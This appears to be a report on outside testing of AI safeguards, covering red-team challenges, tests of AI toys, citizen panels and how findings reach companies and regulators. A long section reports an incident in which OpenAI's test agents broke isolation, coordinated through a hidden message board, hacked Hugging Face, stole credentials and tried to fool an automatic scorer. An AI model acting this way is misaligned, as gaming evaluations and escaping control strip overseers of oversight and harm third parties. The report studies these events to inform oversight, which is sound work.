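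The organizers shared the results with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus, as Crouse reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (2023). The public didn't get a full report until the following April. Staff from Cohere and Google helped write it, and the companies that took part could review it before publication, although the authors say they did their analysis independently. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses* notes that the report doesn't claim to settle how common such failures are. It couldn't, because the participants were trying to cause failures and most had less than an hour to learn how.

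Later events changed the design. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, the organizers of DEF CON's 2024 challenge were more interested in major flaws in a model than in one-off tricks. Finding major flaws is more useful to a developer, who can block a single trick without fixing the weakness behind it.

Another competition had fewer participants, but they were far more persistent. NIST, the U.S. standards agency, reports that just over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, or roughly 600 each. They found at least one successful attack against each of the 13 models. This is good evidence that determined attackers can succeed, but we can learn little from it about what happens to ordinary users, who don't make hundreds of attempts.

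### Singapore's multilingual challenge

In late 2024, Singapore's government looked for cultural bias that testers in the United States or Europe would probably miss. It worked with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that had helped run the 2023 DEF CON event. Research institutes and agencies in nine Asian countries helped find 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology. The experts came to Singapore for the tests, and another 308 people from seven countries took part online.

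Before testing began, the experts discussed which stereotypes mattered most in their own countries. The Indian experts added caste, and the South Korean experts added physical appearance. The Vietnamese experts wanted to test for bias against young people because Vietnamese society gives older people more respect.

The testers had to write like ordinary users, without hacking tricks. They tested Claude 3.5, a Llama model and two smaller models, all under code names. When a tester thought an answer was biased, she flagged it and explained why, and an annotator accepted or rejected the claim. Testers earned three points for succeeding with one prompt, two points for succeeding with two, and one point for succeeding with three. Teams got bonus points for covering more kinds of bias.

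The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from IMDA, the government agency that ran the exercise, describes failures that an outsider could easily overlook. One tester asked for a conversation among three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model followed local stereotypes, giving the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. A Thai team gave a model a false and insulting definition of an idiom about older women, and the model repeated the insult. The idiom usually describes someone made clever by experience.

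| Part of the challenge | Answers flagged by testers | Accepted as biased | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 61% |

The percentages in the last column show how often annotators agreed with testers who flagged an answer as biased. They are not failure rates, because calculating those would also require counting the answers testers didn't flag.

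IMDA suggests that safeguards may be weaker in regional languages than in English. That is plausible, but the scoring could explain some of the gap. Staff connected with IMDA scored the English answers, while annotators from each country scored the regional ones, so the English scorers may have been stricter about what counted as a failure. Bilingual annotators could settle this by scoring replies to the same prompts in both languages.

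The points also affected the results. IMDA reports that 86% of the successes took only one prompt, but testers earned the most points for succeeding in one prompt. Some prompts forced a model to choose between two groups, and the model may just have picked whichever group came first. IMDA recommends reversing the order to check.

Finding and training enough annotators was the hardest part, and many disliked having to label borderline answers as either harmful or harmless. IMDA planned to turn the prompts into benchmarks that others could run automatically. Singapore held another challenge in 2026, this time on whether AI apps leak data. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that participants from 14 countries again found inadequate protection across languages.

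### How consumer groups tested AI toys

Consumer groups can buy products and test them. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund has published an annual report on dangerous toys for 40 years, mostly about hazards such as choking and lead. It bought four toys containing AI chatbots for Murray, Cross and colleagues' *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (2025). One couldn't stay connected to the internet, so the group fully tested only three.

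The researchers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence. They held both brief conversations and sessions lasting ten minutes to an hour. They also checked the toys' privacy features and parental controls, and whether the toys discouraged a child from leaving.

All three toys tended to dodge questions about sex, drugs and violence early in a conversation, but they differed much more in longer sessions. Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy and running OpenAI's GPT-4o, discussed sexual topics in depth and told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. Miko 3, a small robot, suggested looking for matches in a kitchen drawer or near the fireplace, even though the researchers had set the user's age to five. Grok, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio (unrelated to xAI's model), refused to answer most such questions.

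Some failures came from the toy itself. Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the abbreviated name of a shooting game intended for players 17 and older, and started talking about the game. A developer who tested only by typing questions to the chatbot would not have found this problem.

Murray and colleagues describe the replies as a sample and don't give failure rates. Parents deciding whether to buy a $99 bear may not need failure rates, but three toys can't represent the whole market.

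When PIRG asked OpenAI about toys, the company said its rules require developers to keep minors safe, and that it monitors use and offers developers tools to detect harmful content. After the report came out, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). The National (2025) reports that FoloToy changed its bear after an internal safety audit.

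After testing one toy, PIRG tested the access limits that should have kept such toys off the market. It signed up as a developer to see how easily another toymaker could get access to the models. Futurism reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive vetting questions, and that only Anthropic asked how the group planned to use its models.

Common Sense Media also warned parents about AI toys after its own research. In its survey of 1,004 parents of children up to age eight, 49% had bought such toys or were considering them. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that Curio welcomed the group's questions, while the makers of Miko 3 and another toy, Bondu, didn't respond to the newspaper. In California, State Senator Steve Padilla proposed a four-year ban on making and selling AI companion chatbots for children. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys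 pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) says the toy findings were adding to calls for regulation.

Both groups campaign for stricter rules, and they know little about what the makers did before selling the toys. In a statement published by Fairplay, a child advocacy group, PIRG's R.J. Cross said the public had "practically no idea how AI toys are being tested before release".

### How a citizens' assembly works

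Consumer groups can report what a toy did, but they have no mandate to decide how much risk all parents should accept. Polls include more people but give them little time to think. The Quinnipiac poll's question on independent safety standards, as Austin quotes it, included the words "even if it slows down AI development" but not how much slower development would be or what people would lose.

A citizens' assembly gives a group of residents time to consider such details. A citizens' jury is a smaller version, often with 12 to 25 members. Both usually work like this:

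1. Organizers send invitations to randomly chosen addresses. If 10,000 letters produce 400 volunteers, a computer might draw 40 who match the population by age, sex, education and region. Organizers pay them and cover costs such as childcare, so that people on low incomes can attend.
2. An advisory group whose members disagree about the subject approves the background material and the list of experts.
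3. Members question the experts and can ask for others.
4. Members discuss the evidence in small groups. Facilitators keep confident speakers from dominating but don't give their own opinions.
5. Members write and vote on recommendations. The authority that convened them replies in public by a fixed date and gives reasons for anything it rejects.

Choosing members by lottery makes it hard for a company or campaign group to fill a citizen body with its supporters. The members still won't be perfectly representative, because people who don't care about AI are less likely to volunteer. Organizers can partly correct for this by asking volunteers about their attitudes to AI before the draw.

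### What panels on AI have decided

In February 2019, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, and researchers in Manchester held two juries on AI. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. The jurors considered whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if this made it less accurate. They discussed diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and choosing offenders for rehabilitation.

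The jurors generally put accuracy first in the two medical cases, but in hiring and criminal justice they valued an explanation at least as much. The regulator drew on the results for its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, which asks organizations to consider the setting. This is a good model for judging safeguards because the jurors weighed a real tradeoff and a public body was waiting for their answer.

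Later panels considered broader questions and had less obvious influence. In November 2023, 11 people chosen by lot attended public events around Britain's AI Safety Summit. By the end of the week they had made seven recommendations, including a global governing body for AI. The government had not committed to acting on them.

In early 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council, a panel of 60 residents met in Brussels over three weekends. They produced nine key messages on how the EU should approach AI. EU negotiators had already reached a deal on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in December 2023, so the panel came too late to shape it. The panel's advice could still inform later policy, but it would be hard to trace a particular decision to that advice.

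### A 40-person panel on a chatbot for teenagers

Suppose a state regulator asks 40 residents whether a chatbot for teenagers is safe enough in conversations about self-harm. Testers have found 12 failures in 300 conversations, the same 4% rate as in the earlier example. In ten of the failures the chatbot never suggested getting help, and in the other two it gave a reply that clinicians thought would increase the danger.

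The panel needs to know how uncertain those numbers are, especially for dangerous replies, whose true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.4%. Members also need to know who wrote the test conversations, how closely those conversations resemble real ones, and what teenagers would do without this chatbot, since some would talk to a parent and others would use a chatbot with no protections.

Percentages are hard to judge without knowing how many people they affect. If teenagers in the state have 100,000 such conversations a year, and the test is realistic, a 4% failure rate means 4,000 failures, including about 670 dangerous replies.

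Suppose the developer can use a stricter setting that cuts failures from 4% to 1% but raises the share of harmless conversations that trigger a needless crisis warning from 2% to 6%. If there are two million harmless conversations a year on related subjects, such as a breakup or a sad novel, the state would have 3,000 fewer failures and 80,000 more needless warnings each year. That is about 27 extra warnings for each failure avoided.

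An engineer can't calculate whether this is a good exchange. One parent may think the benefit easily justifies 27 unnecessary warnings. A teenager may reply that constant warnings would make her stop confiding in anything. The panel would then want a psychologist to say how likely that is.

| Question | Who should answer it |
|---|---|
| Was the test sound, and how uncertain is the 4%? | Testers and statisticians |
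| Which replies increase the danger? | Clinicians |
| Should a reply that is kind but omits a referral count as a failure? | The panel, after hearing from clinicians and teenagers |
| Will the stricter setting work as the developer claims? | Engineers and outside testers |
| Are 3,000 fewer failures worth 80,000 more warnings? | The panel |
| Does the product comply with the law? | Regulators and courts |

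The panel might decide, by 31 votes to 9, that the stricter setting should be standard and that dangerous replies must fall below one in a thousand. Specialists would then have to design a test for this limit. To show that it is met, they would need about ten times as many conversations as in the original test, with no dangerous replies. The panel could also reject every available setting and recommend withdrawing the product for younger users.

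The panel is too small for its vote to measure public support precisely. If the panel had split 24 to 16, support in the population could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%, even with a perfect random sample. The regulator can learn more from the members' reasons for their votes, including those of the minority.

The panel's membership is also a problem, because most lotteries draw only adults, but the people at risk are aged 13 to 17. The regulator could reserve places for teenagers, with their parents' consent and support from counselors. Otherwise a majority of adults might accept a risk that falls on a small number of distressed children.

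Convening the panel before the test as well as after it would help. At the National Academies workshop, Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said that people without AI expertise rarely get a meaningful say in how evaluators measure AI. Here, deciding not to count missing referrals as failures would reduce the failure rate from 4% to under 1% without any change to the chatbot.

### Criticisms of citizen panels

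The regulator in this example asked a question the company might have preferred to avoid, but when companies run the process, they choose the question. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) cites interviews with AI practitioners suggesting that commercial labs tend to consult the public quickly and on narrow matters. A company might ask a panel how its chatbot should speak to teenagers but never ask whether to offer them a chatbot. One remedy is to let the panel rewrite its question on the first day.

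Companies also decide how much influence the public's answers have. In 2023 Anthropic recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude. It used the results to train an experimental model, and later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude itself.

Governments ignore citizen panels too. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. A promise to reply in public lets people see when a recommendation is refused, though it can't force anyone to accept one.

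Organized interests can influence a panel without controlling the lottery that selects its members. They can push for friendly experts, help write the background material or pay for the exercise. AI companies have an advantage because they hold most of the data about their own products, and a panel may have nobody else to ask. Campaigners for strict AI rules also fund public consultations. Publishing the names of the funders and of the experts chosen and rejected would let others see whether the evidence was balanced.

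Cohen and Suzor also worry that seeking consensus can hide conflict. People who are used to meetings may sound more reasonable than people who are angry or upset, and organizers may take silence for agreement. Even a well-chosen group can lack anyone who knows how a harm affects a particular minority. General-purpose AI makes such gaps worse because new uses keep appearing, and each affects different people. Publishing vote counts and minority reports makes conflict within the group harder to hide, but it can't supply the views of people who weren't there.

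### Ways to contest a decision

Cohen and Suzor conclude that people also need ways to challenge decisions from outside these forums. They name three conditions for this: the ability to organize, a separation of powers, and access to independent information.

Suppose some Filipino parents notice, a year later, that the teen chatbot in our example often misses warning signs in Tagalog. They can challenge the panel's decision only if they can find each other and pay for a test. Cohen and Suzor suggest that companies seeking more participation will probably have to invest heavily in helping outside groups build skills and keep operating. A group that takes the money would be wise to insist that the company can't withdraw it after a bad result.

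Someone other than the company also has to rule on the challenge. Austin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a body to coordinate testing and incident reports, modeled on the one through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The SEC, a government agency, supervises the brokers' body, but Austin points out that the AI body has no such supervisor. If the AI body rejected the parents' complaint, they could not appeal to a higher authority within that system.

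The parents also need information the company hasn't selected. They can show through their own tests that the chatbot fails in Tagalog, but they need the company's records to learn how many Tagalog speakers it has failed. The regulator could require the company to release those figures whenever an outside group finds a failure that others can reproduce, and could reconvene the panel if the figures differ greatly from what its members were told.

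A right to challenge decisions favors groups with time, money and lawyers. Companies could also use it to delay any limit that a panel recommends, though keeping the existing limit in force during a challenge would remove much of the reason to delay. A panel chosen by lot can hear from people who would never organize a campaign, so there is a good case for having both a panel and a right to challenge.

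Some protest will stay outside official channels. Cohen and Suzor cite activists in San Francisco who disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on the hoods. They don't think every challenge should go through a formal procedure, partly because institutions can use consultation to absorb opponents' energy without changing anything.

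## Getting outside findings acted on by companies, auditors and boards

Many outside findings have to reach more than one recipient before anything changes. For example, parents who find that a chatbot misses warning signs in Tagalog can report the problem to the developer, but the developer may ignore them. A regulator may take them seriously but can't repair the chatbot.

### Where a finding can go

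| Recipient | What it can do with a finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Reproduce the failure, search its logs for real cases, repair the safeguard or withdraw the product | May dispute the finding or do nothing |
| Its auditor | Rerun the test with internal access, then revise or withdraw a conclusion | Can't order a repair, and confidentiality may prevent a reply to the tester |
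| Its board | Order a repair, a delay or an investigation | Gets most of its information from management and rarely explains its decisions |
| A regulator or attorney general | Demand documents, seek penalties or sue | Often slow, and needs a law that the company may have broken |
| A court | Compel evidence and order the company to change | Acts only when someone sues, and may take years |
| The public | Stop using the product, repeat the test, press officials to act | Can't order a repair, and attackers read the news too |

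It usually makes sense to tell the developer first, because nobody else can repair the safeguard. Contacting the auditor becomes useful if the company replies that the safeguard has already passed an audit. Reporting to the board makes most sense when managers haven't answered by an agreed date. The report also leaves evidence that directors knew of the problem, which matters to their legal duty of oversight.

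State attorneys general can use consumer protection law, which bars companies from misleading the public. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, each in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. A tester who wants to help with such a case should send the company's exact safety claim, its date and the evidence that contradicts it, because a failure rate alone doesn't show that the company misled anyone.

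Outsiders can also sue. A Russian news item, Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, reports that the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in November, demanding a halt to AI development. Private plaintiffs usually have to show that the defendant harmed them. Under California's unfair competition law, they must have lost money or property, but this condition doesn't apply to the state's attorney general.

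Legislators can question executives in public and demand documents. They can also act quickly, as Senator Hawley did when he opened an investigation the day after Reuters published Meta's chatbot rules.

### Urgent and hazardous findings

Testers should decide how soon to report a flaw by how urgent it is, and how much detail to give each recipient by how dangerous the details are. A chatbot that encourages teenagers to hurt themselves is an urgent problem but safe to describe, so the tester can tell the developer the same day and warn parents soon afterward. A working way around a filter on biological weapons is both urgent and dangerous to describe. The developer and a government institute should get the full attack immediately, while the public learns only that a flaw exists, preferably after it is fixed. A filter that wrongly blocks some of a nurse's questions is usually neither urgent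 nor dangerous to describe, so the ordinary disclosure process is enough.

If someone is in immediate danger, emergency services are the first contact. For less immediate dangers, California's SB 53 required the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. The law defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a tester with a different kind of finding may need to report it elsewhere.

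Victims of an attack have to make these choices quickly. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, discovered that AI agents had broken into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws that had let the agents in, replaced the stolen credentials and told law enforcement. It published an account on July 16, three days after the attack ended, without knowing who was behind the attack. Waiting to find out would have made the account more complete but delayed its advice that users replace their own access tokens.

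### Who found what in the Hugging Face attack

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking ability in an environment meant to be isolated. OpenAI later published a technical report describing what its staff had noticed and when. The table combines that report with the other main documents.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they found or did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team | Saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
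| June 27 | OpenAI's security responders | Traced suspicious activity to a hacking test; on-call staff advised that the test needn't stop |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI | Found that agents had taken over an internal service, shut it down, made repairs and resumed testing |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | Disclosed an attack by AI agents of unknown origin |
| July 17 | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
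| July 19–20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI investigated a new alert and found Hugging Face credentials; Hugging Face had already replaced two of them |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Announced publicly that its models were responsible |
| July 29–August 16 | METR and Redwood Research | Studied the agents' behavior during six days at OpenAI |
| August 26 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood | Published OpenAI's report and a separate independent one |
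| November 16 | California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI |

Hugging Face had good evidence that agents had attacked it, including a log of more than 17,000 events. But it wrongly assumed the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI research model, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of their safeguards for the test. Hugging Face needed information from OpenAI to learn this.

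Internal access also revealed the scale of the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators could also read the agents' reasoning, which they could not have seen without internal access. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI, in a report published the same day, described the attack as an attempt to find or steal the answers. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better wouldn't stop agents that were trying to fool the scorer.

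METR's evidence was also limited. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader one, bringing the total to about 1,300. That was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that its analysis was misleading.

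OpenAI also decided which questions the investigators would answer. It asked them to cover June 26 to July 13, and almost everything they read dated from July 7 or later. They didn't examine the warning signs in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The public therefore knows about the missed warnings mainly from OpenAI itself. Admissions against a company's interest are fairly good evidence, but OpenAI may have left out other warnings.

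The press mostly explained the attack and did less to uncover it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) brought the victim's account to a wider audience the day before OpenAI came forward. In August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the missed signals described in OpenAI's report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the independent investigators had been asked to study only a few days. The two reports are 37 and 91 pages long, so it was useful for journalists to pick out the important parts.

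Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI took responsibility. Without that statement, the public would have depended on OpenAI to reveal that the attack had happened. OpenAI might well have discovered its own role anyway, since its own alert on July 19 led it to the stolen credentials and it would presumably have contacted Hugging Face about them.

Hugging Face, the victim, also found that the safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its attempts to analyze the attack, because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, and said it was reporting the problem to the companies concerned. An audit that measures only how many attacks a safeguard stops would miss this harm to defenders.

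### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state sued on November 16. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it had strict controls. The state argues that this was unfair competition and a public nuisance (conduct that harms a community at large). No court has ruled on these claims.

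The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found. If the complaint is accurate, it took a state official with legal powers to get the number from OpenAI. The public still can't tell what OpenAI counted as losing control. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

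The complaint and OpenAI's report seem to differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. According to the state, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its report, OpenAI credits its own monitoring for the July 19 alert. The programmer Simon Willison built a timeline from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), he writes that OpenAI found out it was responsible when it asked for the stolen credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. The accounts mostly fit together if OpenAI noticed by itself that its agents were misbehaving but needed Hugging Face to connect this to the attack. On the broader allegation of missed warnings, OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

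The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to. Its spokesman told NPR, in a story KPBS carried, that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have reported that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Those reports suggest the problem is less specific to OpenAI, but they don't resolve the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its controls.

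The penalties may matter less than the evidence the case produces and the changes a court could order. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person misled, which could make the total far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. As the case proceeds, the state's lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which METR could not do. The attorney general's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, so researchers and employees can still contribute evidence.

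### When an audit and an outside test disagree

Suppose an auditor concludes that a chatbot's protections for teenagers operate effectively in conversations about self-harm, and outsiders then find 12 failures in 300 conversations (4%). Readers can compare four things before deciding that either the auditor or the outsiders are wrong.

| | The audit | The outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The March release | The June release |
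| Users | Accounts of all ages | Accounts registered to 15-year-olds |
| Failure | The chatbot never displays a crisis line | It never encourages the user to contact anyone, or it gives a dangerous reply |
| Sampling | 60 real conversations that the company's monitoring had flagged | 300 scripted conversations, half with warning signs that emerge gradually |

An update between March and June could explain the whole gap. If the company has withdrawn the March version, only the company can check this, which its engineers could do by running the 300 conversations on a stored copy. The effect of different users is easier to check, because the auditor can separate out the teenagers in its sample, though there may be very few.

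When the two sides define failure differently, each can score its own conversations by the other's rule. If the chatbot displayed a crisis line in six of the 12 conversations that outsiders counted as failures, and in every conversation outside those 12, the auditor's rule would count only the other six as failures, a rate of 2%. Clinicians could then say whether displaying a crisis line is enough.

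Sampling is the hardest to check. The auditor found no failures in 60 conversations, but that sample was too small to rule out the outsiders' figure of 4%. A safeguard with that failure rate would show no failures in 60 conversations about 9% of the time (0.96^60). The sample also came from conversations that monitoring had already flagged. If monitoring and the chatbot tend to miss the same subtle signs, the auditor would rarely see the worst cases.

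The outsiders' sample can also overstate how often the safeguard fails in ordinary use. Suppose 11 of their 12 failures occurred in the 150 gradual conversations and one in the 150 explicit ones, giving failure rates of 7.3% and 0.7%. If only a tenth of real conversations about self-harm are gradual, the expected overall rate is 0.1 × 7.3% + 0.9 × 0.7%, or about 1.3%. An auditor whose criterion allowed 2% could reasonably pass the safeguard. The outsiders would still be right that it fails about one in 14 teenagers who reveal their distress slowly, and the company would have good reason to work on those conversations.

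Sometimes the results still contradict each other after the comparison. For example, the auditor might repeat the test with 300 similar conversations, using the same version, kind of account and scoring rule, and find no failures. If the true failure rates were equal, the chance that all 12 failures would fall in the outsiders' half is less than one in 4,000. Somebody has probably made a mistake, such as misconfiguring an account, or the model may have recognized one of the tests. Both sides should then run a small test together and score it without knowing whose conversations they are reading.

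### How much audits and outsiders find together

Suppose a company's safeguards have 100 failures. Auditors find 60 of them and outsiders find 30. If the two searches are independent, the outsiders find 30% of the failures the auditors found (18) and 30% of those they missed (12), so together the two groups find 72. In general, if auditors find a share *a* and outsiders find a share *b*, the combined share is *a* + *b* − *ab*, here 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.18 = 0.72.

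Independence is a strong assumption. If outsiders find only failures the audit already found, which could happen if they copy the auditor's test questions, the total stays at 60. If there is no overlap, the total rises to 90.

Outsiders can therefore add more by searching where auditors are weak. Suppose 50 of the failures are visible in the product and 50 are internal. The audit finds 40 of the internal failures but only 20 of the visible ones, while outsiders find 30 visible failures and no internal ones. Even if the audit and the outsiders search the visible failures independently, outsiders find 18 that the audit missed. Together they now find 78 failures, although each finds as many as before.

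The overlap between the auditor's list of failures and the outsiders' list gives a rough estimate of how many failures there are. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking and releasing some animals and then counting the marked ones in a second catch. If the auditor finds 60 failures, outsiders find 30, and 18 are on both lists, multiplying 60 by 30 and dividing by 18 gives an estimated total of 100. The two lists contain 72 different failures, which suggests that 28 remain undiscovered. The estimate is far too low when both parties have the same blind spots. If all 30 of the outsiders' failures were on the auditor's list, the estimate would be 60, which would suggest that none remained undiscovered. If outsiders share their list, an auditor could publish the overlap count without revealing the failures themselves.

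Companies may also leave some of the failures that are found unrepaired. Suppose an audit finds 60 of 100 failures and outsiders find another 12. If the company repairs 90% of the audit's findings but only a quarter of the outsiders', it repairs 54 and three respectively, or 57 in total. The outsiders would have raised the share of failures found by 12 percentage points but the share repaired by only three.

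### How findings get lost

A company can ignore a report without rejecting it. The usual sign is a reply that thanks the tester but names nobody responsible and gives no date for a decision. Outsiders can set a deadline in their first message and say that the report will go to the board's safety committee or a regulator after that date. Reports can also stall inside companies. An OpenAI team noticed the agents' message board in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still hadn't recognized its significance. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a remedy from METR, which wants companies to log cases of agent misbehavior systematically and investigate the most serious, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work.

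A fix that nobody has retested deserves little confidence. OpenAI made repairs on July 5 and 6 and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. On July 8, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. An announcement of a fix that gives no test, date or version is a warning sign. Testers can ask for all three, then run the attack again with variations.

Companies may also cite an audit to dismiss evidence that the audit never covered. After California sued, OpenAI's spokesman listed "detailed technical and independent reports" among the steps the company had taken, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Publishing those reports counts in OpenAI's favor, but METR's report covered only one incident and left out the planned repairs, so it can't show that OpenAI has solved the problem. A commenter on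 the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of imposing extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. When a company quotes an audit's conclusion without its scope, journalists can ask the auditor whether it examined the disputed safeguard. Auditors can insist on a contract that lets them publicly correct any misuse of their work.

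False alarms can persist because the correction reaches fewer people than the original claim. For example, a headline could easily misreport OpenAI's 80 reported losses of control as 80 cyberattacks, and the mistake would be hard to undo. The sign of a persistent false alarm is that people keep repeating a claim after someone has disproved it, or that the tester won't release the records needed to check it. Testers should put the correction at the top of the original report and send it to everyone who received the report, including regulators. If the company tightened a filter because of the mistake, testers should also ask it to consider reversing the change, since users may still be getting needless refusals.

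## What outsiders have found in other fields that auditors and boards missed

Outsiders haven't been testing AI long enough to show how often they find failures that auditors missed, but journalists and researchers have been checking companies' accounts and testing their engines for decades. They have exposed some very large failures, though often with help from an employee or a regulator.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

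In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) investigated who first exposed large American corporate frauds. The Journal of Finance published the study in 2010. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. American law firms sue almost automatically when a company's share price falls sharply on bad news, so such a list would miss few big frauds. They kept only American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. These are alleged frauds, because the companies settled before a verdict, almost always without admitting wrongdoing.

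In 152 of the cases studied in "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?", someone other than the company's management or board exposed the fraud. The researchers read about 800 news items per case to find out who had started the process of exposing it. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called the whistleblower.

| Who exposed it | Share of the 152 cases |
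|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| The press | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job includes checking company accounts, together exposed fewer than one in five of these frauds. Weighting the cases by fines and settlements raises the press's share to 24% and lowers the auditors' to 7%. A reporter gains more from exposing Enron than from exposing a little-known company. Large AI developers will probably attract reporters' attention, but a small company that uses one of their models in a toy may not.

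Of the groups in these figures, only the press clearly counts as public assessment, since employees have inside access and regulators have legal powers. Even for the press, Dyck and colleagues can't rule out that employees secretly tipped off some of the reporters.

Of the employees who exposed a fraud and gave their names, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to come forward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care companies often bill the government, and people who expose fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of what it recovers. By contrast, the study found no evidence that a 2002 law protecting whistleblowers had any effect. California's SB 53 gives some AI employees protection but no reward, so it may not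 lead many of them to come forward.

Auditors had little reason to speak up either. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds were exposed some other way. But auditors' share of fraud detections rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. Better rules for AI auditors could likewise leave less for outsiders to find.

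The study can't measure how much fraud boards prevent, because a board that stops a fraud early leaves no lawsuit to count. It also doesn't measure how often reporters or short sellers accused an honest company, because the team removed weak cases.

### How much fraud goes undetected

The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen made it possible to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. After the Enron scandal, Andersen's other clients had to hire new auditors, and reporters and investors searched those companies for similar fraud. About a fifth of large public companies had used Andersen, and earlier research suggested that they were no more dishonest than other companies.

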